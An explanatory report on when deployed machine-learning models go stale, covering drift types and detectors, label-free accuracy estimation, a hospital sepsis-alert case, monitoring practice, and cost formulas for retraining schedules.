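# Deciding when a deployed AI model has gone stale and must be retrained or retired

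## What it means for a deployed model to go stale

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers collect data from some period, such as two months of online purchases with the fraudulent ones marked, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the data. Then they freeze the weights and deploy the model, which means putting it to use. Until someone changes the deployed model, it scores each new purchase by patterns from those two months, however much shoppers and thieves have changed since.

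Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, go through a longer training process with two stages. In pretraining, developers run the model through an immense collection of text and adjust its weights until it predicts well how the text continues. The model gains most of its command of language and most of its factual knowledge at this stage. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they do not. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so developers look for cheaper ways to keep a model current. Once the model is in service, its weights stay fixed, like those of the fraud model.

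### Stale and outclassed

A deployed model is stale when it works less well for its current use than it did at release, because the world has changed and the model has not. It is outclassed when it works as well as it ever did but a newer model works better. People often confuse the two because both lead someone to propose a new model, but they require different evidence. Staleness can be shown only by tracking one model over time, whereas comparing a model with a newer one today is enough to show that it is outclassed.

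*Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) found that most earlier research on ageing language models used the wrong set-up. Researchers trained models on data from different years and tested them all on one fixed, later set of texts. The newer models may well do better on such a test, but it doesn't show whether the older ones have declined.

A measure from medicine has the same limit, though it is useful for another purpose. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) studies models that predict suicide attempts, and scores them by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Its "aging effect" for a model that is Δ years old is the average, over the available years t, of

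(AUC of the model trained in year t − AUC of the model trained Δ years earlier) ÷ (AUC of the model trained in year t − 0.5),

with both models tested on patients from year t. If this year's model scores 0.80 and a three-year-old one scores 0.74, the old model has lost 0.06 out of a possible 0.30, or a fifth. A hospital deciding whether to train a new model wants exactly that number. But it does not reveal whether the old model has slipped from 0.80 or scored 0.74 from the start.

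Fraud detection is a clear case of staleness. When fraudsters' transactions are blocked, they change their methods, and a detector fitted to the old methods scores the new ones too low. *Patching the Blind Spots* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this at eBay, where new fraud patterns emerge, the customer population shifts, and the detector gets worse at telling good from bad "with no visible retraining signal". *FraudFox* (2026) isolates the effect in a synthetic example that combines two detectors, one nearly perfect and one nearly useless, and swaps their quality at a chosen moment. Losses jump at once and stay high unless the system adjusts how much weight each detector gets.

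Malware detectors also face opponents who adapt. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test in which researchers trained a detector on the first three months of a 14-month collection and ran it on each later month. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's total. The detector caught between 70% and 96% of this malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families. In the last two months, the original detector caught 96.2% of all malware, while a version retrained monthly caught 99.5%.

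A model can also go stale even when nobody is trying to beat it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of the clinical literature, describes a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland. In that study, models that predicted deaths among emergency admissions got worse between 2016 and 2018.

On the other hand, a changed world does not always make a model stale. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, split a public set of card transactions into an early training period and four later windows. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs had shifted significantly in each window, yet a fraud classifier trained on the early period showed no significant loss of accuracy. A different sort of detector, which looks for unusual transactions without having seen any fraud labels, did decline on the same data: its F1 score, which combines how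 much fraud it catches with how often its alarms are right, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Part of that fall may come from fraud having become rarer. Still, the same shift can leave one model intact and hurt another. (The types of drift have a section of their own.)

The rules of chess, by contrast, have not changed, so an old chess program plays as well on the same computer as it did on the day of its release. The developers of Stockfish, a free program that regularly wins engine championships, report that version 19 gains up to 44 points over version 18 on the Elo rating scale and wins more than three times as many pairs of games as it loses. They reported a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17. Version 17 has therefore been surpassed twice, but it is not stale. It would do worse in a tournament now, but only because the other engines are better.

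The third case is a language model that cannot answer a question about who won last month's election. The United States held midterm elections in November 2026, and a model whose training text ended before then does not contain the results. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains that the company trains Claude on a fixed dataset, so Claude will not automatically have information about candidate announcements or election results. Only the model's knowledge is stale, because it can still translate a letter or find a bug in a program as well as before.

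A deployed model may have outdated knowledge, and it may also be outclassed by newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model still available in Anthropic's apps in November 2026, has a knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data contains little or nothing) at the end of January 2025, and Anthropic now sells Haiku 5.5. Connecting Haiku 4.5 to a search engine would help with its outdated knowledge but wouldn't stop it from being outclassed.

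### Predictions, knowledge and safety evidence

In the fraud case, the model's predictions go stale. The operator finds out when the true outcomes arrive, for instance when cardholders dispute charges, and usually fixes the problem by changing how the system turns inputs into scores.

Stale knowledge shows when someone asks a question whose answer has changed. The operator can often fix this without changing the model, by supplying the missing facts, but the fix is less reliable than it sounds. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, which drew on a study of seven chatbots by the consultancy Dewey Square Group for a nonprofit. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers to questions about how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead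 a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The 13.9% includes answers that were wrong for reasons other than being outdated, so the share due to staleness is unknown, and OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. But the seven included search products such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, so access to the live web had evidently not solved the problem.

The evidence that a model is safe can also go stale, even if the model's answers have not got worse. Before release, developers test a model against the attackers, methods, tools and targets they have in mind at the time. When the threats change, the old test results are still true but no longer sufficient. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that before launching two new models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, it had tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run a political influence campaign from start to finish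 without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards and training in place, but with the safeguards off, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half. Every earlier Claude model was released without that test, so users could not learn from its release documents whether it could run such a campaign. Such evidence is imperfect even when new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict risk in real use.

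Some failures look like staleness but have other causes. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) examines agents, systems in which a language model carries out tasks over many sessions and keeps notes between them. An agent can get worse even when the model's weights don't change, because its stored notes drift. Retraining the model would not address that cause.

### Pinned versions and aliases

Anyone tracking a model over time has to be sure it is still the same model. Most businesses use a language model through the provider's programming interface (API) and choose it by name. The name can be a pinned version, which always calls the same model, or an alias, which the provider can point at a newer one.

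A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is pinned to one version or is an alias that can move to a newer one. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated release of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is pinned. The company calls the belief that such dateless names move to newer models "a common misconception". Google offers "stable" names and a "latest" alias, which it redirects with every new release after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI calls a pinned version a snapshot.

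Customers pin a model version because a new version that is better on average can be worse for them. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes the company's explanation from 2023 that most of its measures had improved in the new version but performance on some tasks might get worse, so it let customers stay on the old one. Anthropic's *Models overview* at one time advised using aliases for experiments and specific versions in production, for a similar reason.

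Pinning a model by name does not guarantee that its behaviour stays the same. Anthropic keeps the weights constant under a given name but may change the systems around them, including request routing and the classifiers that screen for misuse, and it warns that this occasionally produces small differences in behaviour. On its page about model names, Google gave gemini-3.5-flash as its example of a stable name and cautioned that stable models "usually" do not change. Google has since deprecated that model and now automatically sends requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash, so a customer who pinned the old model and missed the notice is using a different one.

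### What an operator can do

The operator can keep the model as it is. Anthropic has done so with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose weights date from 2025.

A developer can leave the model unchanged and update what surrounds it. One way is retrieval, which means fetching current information and giving it to the model with the user's question. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced live vote counts from the Associated Press in ChatGPT on election night. Another way is to change the model's instructions. Anthropic starts every conversation in its apps with a system prompt, a text that users don't normally see. In Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts*, the version of November 9, 2026 tells the model who won the 2024 presidential election. It also describes how export controls led the company to suspend two newer models in June 2026, and adds that Claude knows of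 this "only from this notice". Its election note doesn't mention the midterms, held six days earlier. Such instructions take little effort to add, but somebody has to keep writing them, and Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that the updates don't reach API customers.

Safeguards are protections around a model that the operator can change without retraining it. For its GPT-5.6 Sol model, OpenAI describes classifiers that check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology while the model is generating an answer. In higher-risk cases, the classifiers can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and flagged activity can lead to a review of the whole account. If a new method of attack appears, the operator can adjust these safeguards first.

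Retraining means training the model again, in full or in part, on newer data and then deploying the result. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a risk management system for online commerce that retrains whenever its seven-day health score falls 5% below its level after the last update. Each round uses recent cases that experts have labelled. Over 90 days, the score settled at 86% after the first round and reached 87% after the second.

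Replacement puts a different model into the same role, as Google did with Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the new model performs worse than hoped, the operator may want a rollback to the previous version, which is possible only while that version still exists. Rollback is easiest when engineers have planned for it. Qu and colleagues, for example, designed a set of extra rules to sit on top of a frozen fraud model, so switching the rules off restores the original scores exactly.

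Finally, the operator can retire the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* uses "deprecation" for the announcement that a model will be retired and "shutdown" for the point after which nobody can reach it. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer quotes a notice that the company will shut down four pinned versions of GPT-5 on December 10, 2026. The customer's product runs on one of them, and the customer could not tell from the notice whether the alias for the same model would keep working.

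A team with proof that its model is stale must still choose what to do about it. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) starts with a fraud team that sees its model's error rate climb five percent in an afternoon and must decide whether to retrain at once, wait for stronger evidence or wait for next week's scheduled update. Retraining takes time, and the stale model keeps serving customers until the new one is ready.

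An updated model may also be worse than the one it replaces. Qu and colleagues updated an experimental fraud detector very lightly, with one more round of training on recent data. At the same precision (the share of alarms that are correct), the updated model caught 7.69 percentage points less of the fraud than the frozen one. A fully retrained model never reached the frozen model's precision at any setting they tried. They blame the training data, because other filters had already stopped the most suspicious purchases and the model learned only from those that got through. Leaving the model frozen and adding their rules raised the share of fraud caught by 2.26 points. These results come from an offline test at one company. On a public dataset of bank-account applications without that skew, full retraining achieved higher precision than the rules, though the retrained model missed some fraud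 that it had caught before.

Evidence that a model has gone stale does not by itself justify retraining or retiring it. The operator also has to compare the model with whatever would replace it, taking into account the time and risk involved and the loss of a system whose faults people already know. This report is about what evidence justifies moving from one option to another.

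## How drift is defined and detected

Drift is the general name for a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. To pin down what has changed, statisticians write x for the inputs (the amount of a card purchase, the shop, the hour) and y for the correct answer (fraud or not). The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and answer. It splits into factors in two ways:

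P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is for a given input. P(y) is how common each answer is overall, and P(x | y) is how common each input is among cases with a given answer.

The types of drift differ in which distribution changes. Data drift is a change in P(x), as when a shop starts selling abroad and foreign cards become more common. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calls this feature drift. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x). For example, small gift-card purchases at night used to be innocent but are now often fraudulent. Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same, as when fraud becomes more common but looks the same as before.

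The types of drift can overlap. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a fever, and so do 10% of everyone else. If 5% of a clinic's patients have flu, a patient with a fever has a 30% chance of having it. In an epidemic, when 30% of patients have flu, the chance is 77%. This is label shift, because flu has become more common but its symptoms haven't changed. P(y | x) has also changed, so a model fitted to the old figures now underestimates the risk.

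Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that real changes may not fit any one type of drift. During an epidemic a disease becomes more common, and a mutation or a partly effective vaccine may change its symptoms at the same time. The type of drift also doesn't determine whether it is harmful. In one of their simulated examples, the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, but a model that separates the two classes well still does so after the shift. When the classes were moved close enough to overlap, a large enough label shift raised the error rate.

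Drift also varies in timing. Dasari distinguishes abrupt drift, such as a fraud pattern that changes overnight, from gradual drift, such as tastes that shift over weeks, and recurring drift, such as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Attackers who adapt can cause any of the three. The timing affects which periods a team should compare. A retailer that compares December with November will find drift every year, so a comparison with the previous December would be more useful.

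### Three common detectors

The population stability index (PSI), which is widely used in credit scoring, measures how far the spread of one input has changed. An engineer divides the input's range into bins, often ten, and works out what share of the old data and what share of the new data falls into each. The index is a sum over the bins:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

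Suppose 50% of last year's purchases were small, 30% medium and 20% large, and this year the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The small bin contributes (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5), or 0.022. The medium bin contributes nothing, and the large bin contributes 0.041. The total is about 0.063, which is below the usual alarm level of 0.1 and the level of 0.2 that some teams use instead.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares old and new cases without bins. For every value, it compares the share of old cases at or below that value with the share of new cases, and takes the largest gap. In the example, 50% of the old purchases and 40% of the new ones were small, and 80% and 70% were small or medium, so the gap at the bin edges is 10 points. The test converts the largest gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. A common rule is to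 raise an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05. That takes a gap of about 19 points with 100 purchases in each sample and 6 points with 1,000, so the 10-point gap would trigger an alarm with the larger samples.

Neither method can detect a change that affects only the correct answers. For example, suppose a fraud model flags every large purchase, and each year it sees 500 small purchases, 300 medium and 200 large. Last year 20 purchases were fraudulent, 16 of them large, so the model caught 80% of the fraud. This year thieves have switched to small purchases, only 2 of the 20 frauds are large, and the model catches 10%. The bin shares are still 50%, 30% and 20%, so the PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap are both zero. Applying the same tests to the model's scores wouldn't help, because a frozen model gives the same scores to the same inputs.

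ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, can detect this kind of change because it works on the model's errors. As each correct answer arrives, the program adds a 1 to a list if the model was wrong and a 0 if it was right. It then tries different places to cut the list into an older and a newer part, and compares the error rates of the two. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports a change and drops the older part. Otherwise the list keeps growing. In the basic version, for parts of n₀ and n₁ cases, the threshold is

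√( ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4(n₀ + n₁)/δ) )

where δ sets how much risk of a false alarm the operator accepts. Dasari used a δ of 0.002 on simulated data, because at 0.001 the detector occasionally missed an abrupt drift entirely. With δ at 0.002 and 500 cases in each part, the error rate has to change by 17 points. With 5,000 in each part, 6 points are enough.

ADWIN needs the correct answers soon after the model makes its predictions. It is also poor at detecting slow change, because the older part of its list of recent results already contains some of the new errors. Dasari's comparison of retraining policies over 3,933 runs found that ADWIN failed to detect gradual drift.

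### Why an alarm is not proof of harm

Most models have many inputs, and a team that tests each one separately for drift will get false alarms. If 14 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one fires on a day when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. With 100 inputs it is over 99%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes each test less sensitive to real drift.

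Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms on a public dataset about people's incomes with 14 inputs. Singh drew 30 daily batches from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With ten bins and an alarm level of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when a batch held 50 records, on about 12 days at 150 records, on fewer than two at 200 and on none at 300. The alarms came from random variation, which gives an input that has not drifted an average PSI of roughly 0.18 when 50 records are spread over ten bins.

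Singh's other results are harder to use. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test fired on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size, although even a single test at the 5% level should fire on one or two by chance. Singh credits the Bonferroni correction with substantially reducing false alarms, but the paper's detailed tables show the same counts with and without it. The results do show that a detector with few false alarms may also miss real drift. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the inputs at once, rarely gave a false alarm in its default settings, but it missed nearly all the drift that Singh introduced on purpose.

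With large samples, the problem is instead that alarms are correct but may not matter. When each sample contains a million purchases, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm at a gap of 0.2 percentage points between the cumulative distributions, which is probably too small to affect most models. Like Ozechi, Dasari found that many inputs had shifted with no consistent loss of accuracy, in this case 190 of 428 inputs in card transaction data.

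A fault in the data pipeline, the software that collects and prepares the inputs, can also look like drift. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them will leave. Recorded activity also falls if the software fails to match some users to their listening records and fills in zeros, but those users are no more likely to leave than before. A real drop in listening may call for retraining, but the matching fault calls for a repair, because retraining on the faulty records would build the fault into the model. According to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, even a routine update of a hospital's patient-record system can change how a variable is defined and so make a model's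 predictions wrong.

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, suggests comparing the deployed model with a small "shadow" model fitted to recent data. If the shadow model does much better, the world has probably changed. If both do badly, the problem is more likely to lie in the inputs, the labels or the pipeline. Katz also distinguishes the question behind a drift alarm, "Is this surprising?", from the one the operator has to decide, "Is acting worth it?"

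### Testing only for harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas leave the inputs aside and test whether the model's error has risen by more than the operator is willing to accept. The operator chooses a tolerance in advance, for example 5 percentage points, and the test looks for evidence against the hypothesis that

current error ≤ error at release + tolerance

The operator first measures the model's error on labelled data held back from the training period and calculates an upper bound that the true error at release very probably does not exceed. As the correct answers for new cases arrive, the operator keeps updating a lower bound on the current error. An alarm goes off when this lower bound is higher than the upper bound on the error at release plus a tolerance. In one simulation with 1,000 held-back cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the measured error. With a measured error of 10% and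 a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would then go off only once the current error was almost certainly above 17.5%.

The lower bound needs special care because the operator checks it repeatedly. An ordinary test with a 10% false-alarm rate keeps to that rate when run once, but each rerun on a new batch of data adds another chance of a false alarm. In the simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the cumulative rate soon passed 10%. They instead use confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold simultaneously at all times. This keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below the operator's limit, however often anyone checks.

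One test of the method used distorted images to check for a 10-point rise in error in a network trained to read handwritten digits. Shifting the digit's position was the only distortion that consistently harmed performance, though it would arguably bother a human reader least. A person judging the images by eye would probably have misjudged which distortions were harmful.

The method assumes nothing about what form the drift takes. It does require an error measure with a maximum value and correct answers for a representative sample of cases, though the answers may arrive late. A bank that never learns whether the purchases it blocked were fraudulent, for example, can measure its model's error only on the purchases it allowed. When conditions keep changing, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long run of good results can hide a recent decline. Podkopaev and Ramdas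 address this by starting a new test at every step and acting on the first one that raises an alarm. The resulting guarantee is weaker, because it limits how often false alarms occur on average but does not make them unlikely over the model's whole life.

### Estimating accuracy before the answers arrive

It can take a long time to learn whether a model's prediction was correct. Leest and colleagues note that a bank may learn of a loan default only months after it made the loan. Several methods therefore estimate a model's current accuracy from its inputs and from older, labelled data.

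Importance weighting is the best-known way to estimate a model's current accuracy without new labels. It weights each old case by how common such cases are now divided by how common they were before, and then recalculates the accuracy. Suppose a fraud model is right about 95% of small purchases, 90% of medium ones and 70% of large ones. Last year these made up 50%, 30% and 20% of purchases, so the model's accuracy was 88.5%. This year they make up 40%, 30% and 30%, so the weights are 0.8, 1 and 1.5, and the estimated accuracy is 86%. The method assumes that P(y | x) has not changed. If thieves have moved to small purchases, the true accuracy may be far from 86%, and detecting the error would require new labels.

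Optimal transport matches each new case to a similar old one and uses the old case's answer. It assumes instead that the way the pipeline records the inputs has changed, while the people and the correct answers are the same as before.

Leest and colleagues tested both methods on the streaming example. They simulated a real change in behaviour by including more of the less active users, and a failed match by setting the activity of a random half of users to zero. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The first column gives the error from assuming the score hasn't changed.

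| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed match in the pipeline | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is true but does worse than no method when it isn't. When both changes happened together, assuming no change beat both methods. Leest and colleagues propose identifying the pipeline faults from the system's records, reproducing them on old labelled data, and then reweighting for the change in users. This generally gave better estimates in their experiments, but they had introduced the faults themselves and mostly assumed they could identify them. They have not yet tried the approach on a live system.

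Other methods look for harm without labels less directly. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) compares the answers of several models. If they agree on the old data but disagree on the new data, the deployed model may well be failing. The method provably detects deterioration, but only under assumptions about how the data have changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes an approach by Amoukou and colleagues, who train a second model to estimate the first model's errors. This helps only as long as those estimates remain good on the new data. All these methods replace the missing labels with an assumption, so a team that relies on one should still collect some true labels to check that assumption.

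### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a supplier of patient-record software, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital switched the alerts off. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, write that it did so because the change in patients was causing spurious alerts. In their account, the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which makes this a case of concept drift.

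*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other hospital groups. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) set off an alert each day. Three weeks after the first case, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did. The number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

The hospital learned of the problem from its nurses. Karandeep Singh, the committee's head, recalls in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that they reported alerts "at levels that felt untenable". A simple chart of the share of patients with alerts could have given an earlier warning. Across the 24 hospitals, that share stayed at 9% or 10% for the eight weeks before the first case, then reached 11% one week after it, 15% after two weeks and 21% after three. PSI,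 calculated from the same counts with one bin for patients with an alert and one for the rest, would have been slower to show the change. It is only 0.03 after two weeks and just over 0.1 after three, about when the nurses' complaints led to the pause.

The number of alerts could not show whether they were wrong, however, and Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain why a larger share of them set off alerts. To find out whether the alerts had become less reliable, clinicians would have had to check a sample each week and record which patients had sepsis. They would also have needed the same data from before the pandemic, because the model may have been weak all along. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*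 cites an independent validation in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were right. The evidence for concept drift at Michigan is therefore the clinicians' judgement, which may well be correct. The decision to pause the alerts didn't depend on that judgement, since overworked staff could not have responded to that many alerts even if all of them had been accurate.

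A monitor can look for drift without labels by comparing the distribution of a model's outputs between periods. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of such a monitor in Toronto, using a model that predicts death within two weeks and the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals. The monitor found no shift when it compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier data, but it flagged shifts in April 2020 when it used a moving 14-day window. The test was run on past records, so no hospital had the warning at the time.

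The same study shows how hard it is to guess which changes matter. Finlayson and colleagues list a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage, as a typical cause of trouble, but the monitor detected no shift when two of the Toronto hospitals adopted it. At another hospital, a change in the number of tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, did produce a shift, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

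### How organisations monitor their models

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 77% said they monitor their deployed systems. When asked how, 47% named automated methods, 19% manual checks and 9% feedback from users. It took 40% of them three days or more to find and fix a problem. Respondents complained about false alarms and the work of setting up monitors and choosing alarm levels.

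The 77% figure is probably too high for the whole industry. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, and people who monitor their models may be more willing to answer questions about it. They cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which found that most models in use were not monitored at all. Both results can be true, because a person who monitors one model may not monitor several others.

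There is even less evidence on whether monitoring works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 presented a method or tool. For 45 of these, the review found only claims and no formal evaluation, mostly on monitoring vendors' websites. Another 24 had offline or controlled tests, and nine had been evaluated in live use. Detection and alerts are largely automatic, but people still do most of the work of setting up monitors and investigating the results. None of the sources covered the whole system, from data preparation to business impact, so a team may see that accuracy has fallen without being able to trace the cause.

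Drift is harder to define and detect in language models because a request to summarise a contract, for example, has many acceptable answers, so there is no single y to compare the output with. The review found that tools for these models often use a second language model as a judge to grade answers for qualities such as relevance, harmful content and faithfulness to the source documents. If the system fetches documents before answering, the team has to grade the search separately, or it can't tell whether a bad answer came from missing information or from poor use of it. For agents, the tools record every step as well as the result, since an agent may reach a correct answer through an unsafe action or after many useless ones. The team can then set an alarm level on the average grade, as it would on the error rate of a fraud model.

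This assumes that the judge's grades match what people would say, and will keep matching. The judge is also a frozen model, so it can go stale, and if a team calls it through an alias, its grades may change even though the monitored model has not. People can check the outputs themselves, and respondents to the 2025 survey said they often monitor generative systems by hand because they can't find suitable tools. But they can read only a small sample of a busy system's output. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a small number of true labels to correct a larger number of machine-made ones. Like the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, its method limits the probability of a false alarm and is designed to detect only harmful shifts, but somebody still has to supply the true labels.

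## Deciding whether retraining is worth its cost

A team whose model has gone stale will pay either way. It can pay to retrain the model, or it can keep the model and pay for the extra errors. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put both costs into one formula. They divide time into periods, such as weeks, and let the team decide in each period whether to retrain. Retraining costs c, an error costs e, and the model makes N predictions per period. The total cost of a schedule is then

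eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods), where α = c ÷ (eN)

The ratio α is the cost of retraining measured in errors. If α is 0.05, retraining once costs as much as five extra percentage points of error for one period. Regol and colleagues include in the cost c both computing and the experts who collect and clean the data and deploy the new model. They also note that a new model usually brings more risk.

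The best retraining schedule is the one with the lowest total cost. It is hard to find because that total depends on future error rates, including those of models that nobody has trained yet.

### The best interval when drift is steady

If the error rate rises steadily after each training, simple algebra can show when retraining is worth its cost. Suppose retraining costs $5,000, an error costs $10, and the model makes 10,000 predictions a week. Then α, the retraining cost divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a week wrong, is $5,000 ÷ $100,000, or 0.05. Suppose the error rate also rises by 0.4 percentage points a week (d = 0.004). Each week after training then has 40 more errors than the last, which cost another $400.

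If the team retrains every k weeks, the model has no extra error in its first week, d in its second and (k − 1)d in its last, so the average is d(k − 1)/2. The weekly cost, as a share of eN and leaving out the errors that even a fresh model makes, is

α/k + d(k − 1)/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where its slope, −α/k² + d/2, is zero, which gives

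k = √(2α/d) = √(0.1 ÷ 0.004) = 5 weeks

| Weeks between retrainings | Retraining, per week | Extra errors, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| 3 | $1,667 | $400 | $2,067 |
| 5 | $1,000 | $800 | $1,800 |
| 7 | $714 | $1,200 | $1,914 |
| 10 | $500 | $1,800 | $2,300 |
| 26 | $192 | $5,000 | $5,192 |

The total cost of retraining every week is nearly as high as that of retraining twice a year. Between three and seven weeks, the choice of interval hardly matters, so rough estimates are good enough. A team that overestimates the cost of retraining fourfold would choose ten weeks instead of five and pay 28% too much. *Fresh Enough to Decide* (2026), which deals with sending updated models to networked devices, finds a similar relationship, in which the amount of drift to tolerate before a refresh grows with the square root of the refresh's cost.

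The formula assumes that a new model is deployed immediately. If deployment takes two weeks, every model is two weeks old on its first day, which adds $800 to the weekly cost but leaves the best interval at five weeks. The formula also assumes that retraining fully reverses the rise in the error rate, and that drift never stops. If the world changes once and then settles, the team needs to retrain only once, soon after the change, and a fixed schedule will mostly waste money.

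### Forecasting whether retraining will pay

Regol and colleagues give an upper limit on the number of retrainings that can be worthwhile, whatever the pattern of drift. Let L be the largest difference in error rate between two successive models tested on the same data. If a schedule over T periods already contains r retrainings, one more can reduce the summed error by at most L(T − r)². Once that is less than α, the extra retraining cannot pay for itself, so the best number r* satisfies

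r* ≤ T − √(α/L)

In the example above, L is 0.004 and the limit is 48 retrainings a year, whereas the best schedule has about ten. The limit is mainly useful for showing that a team shouldn't retrain at all, and even for that it is conservative. In a test on synthetic data, retraining stopped being worthwhile when α reached about 0.5, but the limit ruled it out only when α was above 0.96.

To choose when to retrain, a team has to estimate what the stale model is costing. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents CARA, a cost-aware retraining algorithm that bases this estimate on the cases customers ask about. The paper's example is a property firm whose model covers the whole housing market but whose customers only want prices for mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, the model becomes less accurate overall, but no customer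 notices. CARA therefore weights each recent error by how closely the case resembles current queries. It also subtracts the loss the model would have had on those queries when it was trained, so that harder questions alone don't trigger a retraining. It then uses past data to tune one of three rules: retrain when the estimated loss passes a threshold, when the accumulated loss does, or at fixed intervals.

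On three real datasets, the first rule cost 6% to 26% more than the best schedule in hindsight. Retraining whenever ADWIN (the detector that compares older and newer error rates) raised an alarm cost 74% to 286% more. However, these costs are based on CARA's own estimate of the loss. Averaged over all the retraining costs tested, ADWIN gave the more accurate model on all three datasets. On forest-cover data, it reached 80% accuracy after 43 retrainings, while CARA's threshold rule reached 66% after 17. CARA saves money by accepting a less accurate model, which makes sense only if the team has estimated the cost of errors correctly.

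Regol and colleagues object that CARA assumes the data hardly change and that it cannot learn from results that arrive after its initial tuning. Their method, the uncertainty-performance forecaster (UPF), fits a linear regression to a record of how earlier models performed on later data. The regression predicts a model's error rate from its training date, the date of use, the time between them and the recent shift in the inputs. Each forecast is a probability distribution. UPF uses these forecasts to calculate the distribution of total cost if the team retrains now and if it waits, assuming the team follows the same rule later. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining, so the decision is based on plausible bad outcomes.

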